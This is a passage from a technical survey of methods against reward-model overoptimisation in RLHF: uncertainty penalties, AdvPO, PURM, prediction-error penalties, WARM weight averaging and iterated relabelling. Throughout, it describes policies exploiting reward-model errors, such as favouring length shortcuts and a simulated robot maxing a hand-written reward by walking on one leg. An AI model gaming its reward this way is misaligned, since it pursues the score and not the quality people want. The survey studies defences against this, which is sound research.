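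The diversity term had a clearer effect on the uncertainty estimates during policy training. Without it, the spread of the LoRA ensemble rose steeply as the KL divergence went from 0 to 50, so it hardly distinguished good responses in that range from those of overoptimised policies at 50 to 100. With the diversity term, the spread rose gradually from 0 to 100.

A policy trained on the mean score of the diverse ensemble still overoptimised significantly on summaries. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean prevented this across four seeds, giving a lower proxy score and a higher gold score. The policy trained with this penalty also beat ordinary RLHF on both tasks, but that baseline used one fully fine-tuned reward model, so the comparison does not show how LoRA ensembles rank against fully fine-tuned ones.

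### Distance from the training data

A reward model's last layer turns a response's features φ, a list of d numbers, into a score by taking a weighted sum. The preference data determine the weights well for features that varied a lot in training and poorly for the rest. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, turn this into an uncertainty estimate for a single reward model:

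U = b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M = cI + Σφᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the size of the estimate. Suppose there are two features, c = 1, and all 10,000 training responses have the feature values (1, 0). A new response with the same values has an uncertainty of about 0.01b, while one with the values (1, 1) has an uncertainty of about b.

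Developers can calculate M⁻¹ once, before policy training. Estimating the uncertainty for each response then takes about d² multiplications, or 17 million for d = 4,096, which is negligible compared with running a 7-billion-parameter network.

The estimate captures uncertainty due to missing data, but only uncertainty about the last layer's weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that U bounds the reward error, up to a constant, for an infinitely wide network under further assumptions. In practice, they chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 based on how training went, so the proof does not guarantee that the penalty they used bounds the error.

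The formula resembles Zhu and colleagues' penalty, but its matrix sums over individual responses, while theirs used the differences between the two responses in each pair. This matters for a feature that equals 1 in every response. No comparison can measure the feature's weight, because it cancels out in every difference, yet the sum over individual responses counts it as thoroughly covered.

To test the estimate on policy outputs, Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy without a KL penalty, saved its responses every 10 steps and scored them with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. On both the assistant and the summary task, the estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, similar in total size to the single 7-billion-parameter reward model, tracked the gap less well. On summaries,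 the spread of its scores did not rise consistently with the gap, even with five models. Because the ensemble's members were weaker reward models, the comparison shows which method makes better use of a given amount of memory, but not which measures uncertainty better.

### Penalising the average shift

Zhang, Ton and colleagues use the estimate in a method called adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO). The policy maximises its reward under the least favourable last-layer weights that remain plausible given the data. If ŵ is the fitted weight vector, the plausible ones satisfy (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b². The method measures reward relative to reference responses, for which the researchers used the preferred responses in the dataset. Let g be the policy's average features minus those of the references. The worst case then has an exact solution:

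ŵᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Ensembles usually penalise each response separately, whereas AdvPO penalises the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference responses. Suppose half of the policy's responses differ from the references by +1 in some unfamiliar feature and the other half by −1. Separate penalties would lower the reward of every response. The differences cancel under AdvPO, because an error in that feature's weight would overrate one half as much as it underrated the other. AdvPO is therefore less cautious, but the cancellation is safe only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features.

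The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the win and loss percentages for the method named first.

| Comparison | Assistant, 200 prompts | Summaries, 100 prompts |
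|---|---|---|
| Separate feature-distance penalties vs. PPO | 33.5 – 27.0 | 50 – 30 |
| Separate feature-distance penalties vs. ensemble of three 3B models | 39.5 – 31.0 | 64 – 26 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0 – 20.0 | 75 – 18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5 – 25.0 | 55 – 39 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 – 30.5 | 74 – 17 |
| AdvPO vs. LoRA ensemble | 65.5 – 19.0 | 84 – 16 |

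Much of AdvPO's lead on summaries came from the reference responses. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the 16-point lead is about 10 points. On the assistant task, the separate penalties led PPO by 6.5 points, barely more than the standard error.

The LoRA ensemble performed far worse than its competitor here, although Zhai and colleagues had good results with LoRA ensembles. Zhang, Ton and colleagues tried two versions with five adapters, one of which followed the original paper, and reported the better one. How well LoRA ensembles perform evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

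### Reward models that predict a distribution

A reward model can also learn to output its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, PURM, that represents the reward for a response as a normal distribution, with one final layer for the mean μ and another for the standard deviation s. PURM predicts a preference between two responses by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability σ(z) over score gaps z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂².

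A wide distribution pulls the prediction towards one half. If the mean gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 with no spread and about 0.62 when both standard deviations are 2. This spread raises the loss from 0.31 to about 0.48 when the label agrees with the prediction, and lowers it from 1.31 to about 0.97 when the label contradicts it. Training therefore narrows the distributions for pairs the model ranks correctly and widens them for pairs it ranks incorrectly.

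Labels on a single pair of responses cannot determine both the gap between their mean rewards and the standard deviations. A gap of 2 with both standard deviations at 2 gives a preference probability of about 0.73, the same as a gap of 1 with no spread. The two can be separated only by how the pair relates to other pairs, and nothing in the loss directly makes the standard deviation s large for responses unlike the training data.

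Sun and colleagues do not use s itself as the penalty. They calculate how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for ones that barely overlap. The uncertainty u is the average coefficient over the policy's recent responses, and the reward becomes μ − λu.

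This measure can favour outliers. Suppose recent responses all have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so another typical response has u = 1. A new response with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation has u ≈ 0.01. With λ = 10, it gains 6 points from its higher score and almost 10 more from a smaller penalty. Even if the model gives it a standard deviation of 6, u is only about 0.45. The advantage shrinks as such responses become common, but at first the formula favours the kind of extreme score that overoptimisation produces. The recent responses also answer different prompts, and the zero point of the scores is arbitrary from one prompt to another.

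To test for label noise, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels increasingly agreed on the reversed preference. The spread of a five-model ensemble did not follow this pattern. PURM also gave higher uncertainty to mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than to ordinary chat, whereas the ensemble gave all of them similar values. But they calculated each dataset's uncertainty from the overlap among its own responses, so a high value could mean only that PURM scored all the legal answers alike. Since u combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number, a high value is not enough to tell whether more labels would help.

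The policy-training experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. GPT-4o mini judged the policy's responses against GPT-4o's. Before training, the policy won 14.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward | PPO step with best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
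| Five models, mean − 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM, λ = 10 | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles postponed the decline without raising the peak much, while PURM postponed the decline and raised the peak. PURM's peak came only 64 steps after the ensembles' peak, which may be a single evaluation interval. The improvement came from the penalty, since PURM without the penalty (λ = 0) did about as well as an ordinary reward model. With λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Using s instead of the overlap as the penalty also gave worse results.

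### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapt a technique that reinforcement-learning researchers use to encourage exploration. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The predictor should do this well for familiar text and badly for unfamiliar text. In best-of-n sampling, they subtract its squared error from the reward:

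r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T is the reward model's feature vector and P is the predictor's output. The method needs no preference labels and leaves the reward model unchanged. It targets missing data, but "typical" here means typical of the language model that generates the samples. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on that model's own answers, as a substitute for the reward model's training data. If the two sources differ, a response can look familiar even though no label ever covered anything like it.

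The predictor was trained on answers by a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It was then tested on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and other kinds of reasoning problems from BigBench-Hard. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answer at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
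|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced overoptimisation. But choosing the most typical answer without using the reward beat the reward model on every dataset, and adding the reward to that method helped only on GSM8K. These tests show mainly that a typical answer was a better choice than the one a poor reward model picked.

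Some of the benefit probably came from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute that answer's high prediction error to the missing final-answer format. On another problem, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first.

When the predictor learned to reproduce features from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for reward-model features in the same test. A more powerful predictor reproduced the features with about half the error of smaller ones but selected correct answers slightly less often (78% to 80% of the time, compared with 81% to 82%), apparently because it reproduced unfamiliar features too well.

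Best-of-n is a mild test of such a signal because the candidates all come from an unchanged model. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to produce responses with high reward and low prediction error, whether or not they are good.

### What distance catches and what it costs

Distance can reveal an error that every ensemble member shares, such as the one at 160 tokens in the earlier response-length example, but it does not show how large the error is or where quality begins to fall.

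The reward model in that example adds 0.8 points per token. If a penalty proportional to the distance from 60 tokens, the middle of the data, exceeds 0.8 points per token, the policy stays at 60 tokens and never reaches the ideal length of 100. If the penalty is smaller, the policy keeps writing longer responses without limit. A penalty of k times the squared distance stops the policy at 100 tokens only if k = 0.01, and choosing that value requires already knowing the ideal length.

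None of these distance signals uses information about quality, so they penalise new responses whether they are good or bad. Zhang, Ton and colleagues saw such a false alarm when they tried a Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty from similarity to 2,000 stored training examples. On summaries, its uncertainty estimate rose sharply between steps 100 and 500 of PPO, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed, but the estimate from their main formula did not. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble penalty may also be too cautious about good responses just outside the training data.

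Yu and colleagues prove, in a simplified linear setting, that the prediction-error method comes close to picking the best of n responses as n grows. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on familiar features and that the reward model's errors lie entirely in unfamiliar ones, so ignoring the unfamiliar features loses nothing. When an unfamiliar feature does improve a response, such as a better way to solve a problem, the method's penalty for unfamiliarity discards a real gain.

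Recent work has not settled which uncertainty estimate is best for policy training. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several uncertainty-aware reward models within one framework, but deliberately leaves out PPO to evaluate the estimates separately from the complications of training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), the reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward and uses the median as the score. Policy optimisation then treats the width of the interval between quantiles as noise. The method calibrates these intervals to contain the reward at a chosen rate, but such guarantees ordinarily require new responses to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and policy training breaks that condition.

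## Averaging the weights of several reward models

In *WARM* ("weight averaged reward models"), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging the reward models' parameters before policy training starts, to avoid the memory and computation needed to run an ensemble. Five separate 7-billion-parameter models have 35 billion parameters in total, but averaging them produces one 7-billion-parameter model that scores each response once.

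### The procedure

WARM has four steps:

1. Take a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on demonstrations, as in ordinary RLHF.
2. Add a scoring layer and train only that layer, leaving the rest of the network fixed. This is called linear probing.
3. Fine-tune M copies of the whole network on the same preference pairs, each with a different order of examples and slightly different settings.
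4. Average the parameters of the M copies: φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M.

Linear probing keeps the copies' weights close together because all M copies start with the same scoring layer, which already gives sensible scores. If that layer started with random values, as it did in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, its first errors would disturb the network's internal features more, pushing them in arbitrary directions.

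Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models for 10,000 steps each. They varied the learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the dropout rate between 5% and 10%. The dropout rate is the share of internal values randomly set to zero during training. The runs are independent, so they can take place on separate machines. Training M models still takes M times as much compute as training one, but developers often train several anyway to find good settings, then discard all but the best.

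Each average of M models combines the best M of the ten. Ramé and colleagues ranked the ten by their accuracy on summaries written by other language models, some of which had already been through RLHF. Adding models from best to worst gave higher accuracy than adding them in random order. A developer who has only the original preference pairs could not rank the models this way, because the ranking requires labels on the kind of text that policy training produces.

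### Why averaged parameters can still work

A neural network's score is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a small network might have two internal units. The first detects correct facts, and the last layer adds its value to the score. The second detects padding, and the last layer subtracts its value. Another network with the same two units in the opposite order would give every response exactly the same score.

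Averaging the two networks' scores changes nothing, but averaging their parameters produces a network that scores every response zero. Each unit in the averaged network responds half to facts and half to padding, and the last layer multiplies its output by (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

Networks that can be averaged safely have a property called linear mode connectivity. Let Acc(φ) be the share of preference pairs that a reward model with parameters φ ranks correctly. Two models φ₁ and φ₂ have the property if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

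Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(φ₁) + λAcc(φ₂).

For example, if the two models are right on 76% and 75% of pairs, the property requires the model halfway between them to be right on at least 75.5%, but not to beat the better of the two.

Shared pretraining makes this possible. By the time fine-tuning starts, each internal unit already has a role, and fine-tuning changes the parameters too little for units to exchange roles. According to earlier research that Ramé and colleagues cite, networks trained from scratch lack the property even when they start from the same random values. The property is an empirical finding that has not been proved, but it held for the several pairs of reward models that Ramé and colleagues tested on summaries unlike the training data.

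This requirement rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Their best ensembles combined reward models from five separate pretraining runs, and there is no reason to expect the parameters of such models to correspond. Models from different developers often have different architectures, so their parameters can't be matched one to one. A score ensemble can use all of these models because it combines only their outputs.

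### Close enough to merge, different enough to help

WARM needs its M models to make different mistakes but stay close together. Averaging identical models would achieve nothing, and averaging models that are too different could fail as it did in the two-unit example.

Ramé and colleagues tested four ways of producing a pair of models, in order of increasing diversity:

- two checkpoints from the same reward-model run, at 8,000 and 10,000 steps;
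- two runs that saw the preference pairs in different orders;
- two runs with different learning rates;
- two runs that started from different checkpoints of the SFT model, at 8,000 and 12,000 steps.

Checkpoints from a single run need no extra training, but averaging them gave the smallest benefit. The early checkpoints were less accurate, and the late ones were too similar to each other.

The researchers named the last option Baklava, after the pastry, because a diagram of it is diamond-shaped. The runs branch out from different points in one round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and come together again in the average. The average still works because all the runs share the same pretraining and probed scoring layer. The runs can't start too far back, because a reward model built on a very early SFT checkpoint is much less accurate. The main experiments used checkpoints at 8,000, 10,000 and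 12,000 steps.

On the unfamiliar summaries, all the individual and merged models in these four tests were right on roughly 76% of pairs, and merging two models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. This does not rule out a larger gain in policy training, because Eisenstein and colleagues had found that reward models with almost equal accuracy could differ a great deal once a policy was optimised against them.

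### Why the result resembles an averaged score

Let φ̄ be the average of the M parameter vectors and δᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ the distance of model i from it. For a given response, model i's score is approximately

r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + gᵀδᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ,

where g holds the first derivatives of the score with respect to the parameters and H the second derivatives, both taken at φ̄. The δᵢ add up to zero, so the terms in g cancel when the M scores are averaged. What remains is

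(mean of the M scores) − (score of the averaged model) ≈ (1/2M) Σ δᵢᵀHδᵢ.

The difference between averaging the models' parameters and averaging their scores grows with the square of the distance between the models. Halving the distance cuts the difference to a quarter, so the two methods give almost the same result when the models are close together.

For example, let a response's score be a × b, where a is how strongly the network detects some feature and b is the weight the last layer gives it. Suppose one run ends with a = b = 1.1 and another with a = b = 0.9. Their scores are 1.21 and 0.81, which average 1.01. The averaged network has a = b = 1 and a score of 1.00.

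Weight averaging should therefore have most of the strengths and limits of averaging an ensemble's scores, including that it can't remove errors the models have in common. Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods on unfamiliar summaries and found nearly the same accuracy, with weight averaging slightly ahead.

### Features that only some runs learn

The two methods differ more when one run has learned a feature and another has not. In the a × b example, suppose one run has a = b = 1 and the other has a = b = 0. Averaging the scores gives 0.5, but averaging the weights gives a = b = 0.5 and a score of 0.25. Ramé and colleagues used a simplified model to work out this effect for many runs.

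In this model, a response is either good (y = 1) or bad (y = −1), and several separate features give evidence about which it is. Feature j appears in the response as y·zⱼ plus a little noise, where zⱼ is a fixed vector. The vectors for different features are perpendicular, so one feature does not affect the score for another.

Each training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ. Write fⱼ = 1 if the run has learned it and fⱼ = 0 if not. The run's first layer passes the feature on only if fⱼ = 1, and its last layer gives the feature the weight fⱼzⱼ. The feature's contribution to the score is the product of the two layers:

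fⱼ · fⱼ · y|zⱼ|² = fⱼ · y|zⱼ|²,

because fⱼ² = fⱼ when fⱼ is 0 or 1. Averaging the scores of many runs replaces fⱼ by its average, pⱼ, so the feature contributes

pⱼ · y|zⱼ|².

Weight averaging takes the average of each layer first and multiplies afterwards. The averaged first layer passes on a fraction pⱼ of the feature, and the averaged last layer gives it the weight pⱼzⱼ. The contribution becomes

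pⱼ² · y|zⱼ|².

A feature that 90% of runs learn thus counts as 0.9 in a score ensemble and 0.81 after weight averaging. A feature that 30% of runs learn counts as 0.3 and 0.09, respectively. Weight averaging raises the ratio between the two features from 3 to 9.

These figures are for an unlimited number of runs. With M runs, the expected factor is p² + p(1 − p)/M, which equals p for a single model and approaches p² as M grows.

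| Number of runs averaged | Factor for p = 0.9 | Factor for p = 0.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.195 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.125 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.111 | 7.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.810 | 0.090 | 9.0 |

Two runs already produce part of the effect, and most of it is there by six.

The square comes from the model's two layers. Ramé and colleagues suggest that with L layers the factor would be p^L, so three layers would raise the ratio from 3 to 27. Real networks do not learn each feature either completely or not at all, as the model assumes, and fine-tuned copies of one network probably learn most features to similar degrees. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect some suppression of rarely learned features, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

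### When every run learns the same shortcut

Ramé and colleagues argue that this suppression is useful because the features learned in every run are the most likely to remain predictive on new text. They compare it to the established idea in machine learning that a rule is more likely to reflect a real cause than a coincidence if it works in several different environments.

The environments in that earlier work have different data, which exposes correlations that are coincidental. WARM's runs all use the same preference pairs and pretrained network, which weakens the comparison. If the labellers preferred longer summaries, length predicts the label in every run, so every run can learn to reward it.

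The formula then reduces the better feature's relative weight. Suppose all runs learn a shortcut, so p = 1, and 60% learn a sound feature. Weight averaging leaves the shortcut's factor at 1 and lowers the sound feature's from 0.6 to 0.36. The shortcut then has 2.8 times the weight of the sound feature, compared with 1.7 times in a score ensemble.

That can change which response scores higher. Suppose the sound feature is worth 2 points to any run that has learned it and the shortcut is worth 1 point. Response A has only the sound feature, and response B has only the shortcut. With many runs, averaging the scores gives 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so a score ensemble ranks A higher. Averaging the weights instead gives 0.72 for A and 1.0 for B, so the merged model ranks B higher. With only six runs, A's expected score under weight averaging is 0.80, still below B's 1.0.

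This reversal is an inference from the simplified model, and the experiments in *WARM* did not test for it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limit, writing that if each reward model relies mainly on a summary's length, the averaged model will probably do so too.

### Tests with randomly swapped labels

The formula predicts that weight averaging helps when labelling mistakes are random. To fit a wrong label, a reward model has to learn some detail of that particular example. Different runs are likely to learn different details, so each detail has a low p and weight averaging suppresses it.

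Ramé and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Versions of GPT-3 wrote the summaries, and PaLM-L, a large Google language model, chose the better one in each pair. It reasoned step by step before choosing and judged each pair in both orders, so that position would not affect the result. The reward models were PaLM-XXS models, which are much smaller than PaLM-L. The test on unfamiliar text used 92,000 pairs of summaries written by several PaLM-XS models, which are slightly larger than PaLM-XXS. Some had only been pretrained, some had also had supervised fine-tuning, and others had been through RLHF.

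For this test, the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels at random. They then trained pairs of reward models and compared averaging each pair's weights with averaging its scores.

| Pairs used for the comparison | Weight average compared with score average |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Reproduces the wrong label less often |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
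| New pairs of the same kind | Equally or slightly more accurate |
| Summaries from other models | More accurate |

The merged model has memorised less of its training data, including both correct and incorrect labels, and does better on new text, which fits the explanation. The reduction in memorised errors was the clearest of the four differences. In one example, the individual models had learned nearly half of the swapped labels.

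The advantage on unfamiliar text was much smaller. In Ramé and colleagues' main example, all the accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other, near 71%, though they call weight averaging far better on such text. Random label swaps are also much easier to suppress than a preference that most labellers share.

Ramé and colleagues also expect less memorisation to make reinforcement learning more stable. A reward model that has memorised odd details may change its score sharply when a few words change, and such jumps make policy training unstable. The averaged model should be smoother, but they did not measure smoothness and based this argument on other research.

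### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Ramé and colleagues used two measures to test whether the merged reward model leads to better summaries. One was the score from a larger "control" reward model, which was pretrained separately and ranked 80.1% of the unfamiliar pairs correctly. The other was PaLM-L's preference between two summaries.

The best-of-n experiments selected from up to 8 summaries by a PaLM model (a KL divergence of 1.2 nats) and up to 1,000 by a T5 model (5.9 nats). Averaging the weights of two reward models gave better control scores than using either model alone or averaging the two models' scores, and averaging the weights of six did better still. This was true with correct labels and with 25% of the labels swapped. PaLM-L preferred the summaries chosen by the merged models to a random SFT summary up to 92.5% of the time, but this mostly shows that selection works,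 since single reward models also beat a random summary easily. Stronger evidence for weight averaging comes from direct comparisons, in which no other method won half the time against the six-model average.

As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, accuracy did not reliably identify the best single reward model. With correct labels, the model that ranked unfamiliar summaries most accurately was not the one that chose the best T5 summaries.

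Ramé and colleagues repeated the best-of-n test in a setup like Gao and colleagues' simulation, with the control reward model supplying the training labels. The merged models again outperformed single models and the two-model score ensemble.

The PaLM-XS policies were trained with a version of REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO. As the policies moved away from the SFT model, the control score first rose and then collapsed. It rose higher and collapsed later when the policies were trained with a merged reward model instead of a single one. The best KL penalty was also weaker with merged models, because the policy could move further before its quality fell.

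The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps on the average of six reward models. In comparisons judged by PaLM-L, its summaries beat the SFT model's 99.8% of the time and those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Policies trained on averaged models, even an average of only two, beat the same single-model policy over a wide range of training steps, so the advantage was not limited to one checkpoint.

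Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the last four models were the least accurate. Shared errors could also have contributed, since adding models does not reduce them.

### How far the comparison goes

Ramé and colleagues limited the score ensemble in these experiments to two members because of the computation required. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, so an ensemble of two is a weak version of the method. The ensemble also averaged the scores without penalising disagreement.

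When the average of six models beats an ensemble of two, part of the difference could come from using more models. Comparing two merged models with two scored separately is fairer, and weight averaging did better there too. The experiments don't show whether six reward models scored separately, perhaps with a cautious rule for combining their scores, would match the average of six. This may not matter to a developer with limited memory, since the merged model takes half as much memory as even the two-model ensemble.

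PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged the finished summaries, so the judge may share the reward models' faults. The 79.4% figure is good evidence that the merged reward model stayed closer to PaLM-L's preferences as the policy changed, but much weaker evidence that people would prefer the summaries. The evidence also comes from small models and a single task.

### No measure of disagreement

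A merged reward model gives a single score, which does not show how much the original models would have disagreed. WARM therefore cannot lower the reward where they disagree, and its estimate is not conservative in the strict sense.

Weight averaging suppresses rarely learned features, which removes some rewards that only a few runs would give but weakens penalties in the same way. For a flaw that few runs recognise, it is therefore less cautious than the plain mean of the scores. Suppose three runs out of ten have learned to recognise a serious flaw, and each subtracts 4 points for it. The mean of the ten scores falls by 1.2 points, and the minimum would fall by the full 4 points if the scores were otherwise equal. In the simplified model, the merged network subtracts only 0.3 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.36 points.

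Ramé and colleagues list the lack of an uncertainty estimate as a limitation of weight averaging, but point out that taking the mean often works about as well as more complicated rules. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, the mean did worse than those rules, so lacking an uncertainty estimate probably matters most under strong optimisation.

Developers can recover some of the information lost in averaging if they keep the original M models. They could periodically score a small sample of the policy's outputs with all M models to see whether disagreement is growing, which would take far less compute than scoring every response M times. They could also add a single-network uncertainty estimate, such as distance from the training data, to the merged model.

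### Use in the Gemma models

Google DeepMind used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement-learning stage used improved versions of WARM and two related methods: BOND, which trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling, and WARP, which averages the weights of policies. The weight-averaged reward models were trained on human feedback, whereas the original WARM experiments used AI labels. Other sources of reward included the results of running code and known answers to mathematics problems.

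The report's description of this stage does not give the number of models averaged or explain the improvements. The published results also do not isolate the effect of weight averaging. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had a preliminary rating of 1338 in Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous responses, against 1220 for its predecessor of the same size. But the developers had also changed the architecture, the training data and the way the model learned from a larger one.

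*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before answering. Gemma 4 plausibly still uses weight-averaged reward models, but this description does not confirm it.

Ramé and colleagues also proposed averaging reward models trained on different datasets, for example from different groups of labellers, and updating the average as preferences change. Using different datasets would address the main weakness of the original method, because a shortcut that predicts the labels in one dataset may not do so in another. Runs that never learned the shortcut would lower its p, so weight averaging would suppress it.

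## Labelling the current policy's own outputs

The defences described so far try to make better use of a fixed set of labels. On-policy relabelling adds new labels for the text that the reward model now has to score, so it can correct errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

### The loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the procedure as an algorithm. It starts from the SFT model, and each round has five steps:

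1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask a labeller which response is better.
3. Add the new preference pairs to those from earlier rounds.
4. Train a reward model on the combined data.
5. Optimise the policy against this reward model, then start the next round with the new policy.

The first round is ordinary RLHF. In steps 3 and 5, developers can instead drop the old pairs or restart the policy from the SFT model in every round.

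### Why fresh labels help, and why they go stale

Policy training can make a reward model's error common in the policy's outputs, which makes the error easier to find by labelling them. In an earlier example, a reward model overrated one kind of response by 10 points, and the SFT model produced that kind once in 10,000 times. In 1,000 preference pairs from the SFT model, there is only about an 18% chance that any of the 2,000 responses is of this kind. If policy training then raises its share to 10%, another 1,000 pairs from the trained policy will contain about 200 such responses, and about 180 of the pairs will compare one with a response of another kind. Those 180 comparisons give direct evidence that the reward model's score is too high.

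Fresh labels also help when the reward model is misspecified. In the response-length example, true quality peaks at 100 tokens and the reward model is a straight line. If the policy's responses are spread evenly within 20 tokens of an average length c, the fitted line has a slope of (100 − c)/50. The slope is +0.8 at 60 tokens, zero at 100 and −0.8 at 140. A reward model trained only on the newest labels therefore favours moving the average length towards 100. Every member of an ensemble would receive the same correction.

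Each of these lines is accurate only near the responses used to fit it, so the outcome depends on how far the policy moves before the next labels arrive. Suppose the average length changes by m tokens per unit of slope in each round.

| Average length after | m = 25 | m = 75 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Round 1 | 80 | 120 | 140 |
| Round 2 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Round 3 | 95 | 105 | 140 |
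| Round 4 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 60 |

With m = 100, the policy alternates forever between responses that are too short and responses that are too long, and with a larger m the swings grow. Collecting more labels per round does not help, because each line already fits its own data as well as a line can. Developers have to collect labels sooner or limit how far the policy moves in each round, for example with a stronger KL penalty.

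### Recomputing stored rewards is a different method

Reinforcement-learning researchers also use "relabelling" to mean recomputing stored rewards with an updated reward model, which requires no labeller. Some algorithms store the agent's past experience together with its rewards and train on it many times. When the reward model changes, the stored rewards are out of date, which can make training unstable. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) solved this in *PEBBLE* by relabelling all the stored experience after each update of the reward model.

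Recomputing the stored rewards makes them consistent with the current reward model but adds no new judgements. If the reward model scores some behaviour too highly, the recomputed rewards for that behaviour will also be too high. *PEBBLE* corrects such errors in a separate step, in which a teacher compares new clips of the agent's behaviour.

On a simulated four-legged robot, recomputing the stored rewards significantly improved performance across ten runs. Training with and without this step both used 1,400 comparisons, so the gain came from better use of existing judgements. The technique is less necessary when PPO is used to train language models, because PPO generates new responses and scores them with the current reward model.

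Human comparisons also helped against reward exploitation. Under a benchmark's hand-written reward, a simulated two-legged robot earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on both legs.

### First tests of labelling throughout training

The loop is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran its parts at the same time: an agent acted, people compared clips of one to two seconds, and a reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. They halved the labelling rate each time the number of steps doubled. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks.

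They also tested a version that collected all its labels at the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. In the video game Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. An automatic labeller that followed the true game score supplied the comparisons, so labelling mistakes cannot explain the failure. The reward model learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. In a later experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, a frozen reward model also failed, even though its labels came from another agent's entire training run.

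In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues compared online and offline labelling using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the online version, labellers judged the current policy's outputs throughout training. The researchers trained the reward model once before policy training and 19 more times during it, each time starting again from the original language model. They scheduled three quarters of the labels collected during policy training for its first half. In the offline version, labellers judged only the original model's outputs.

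| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story with positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
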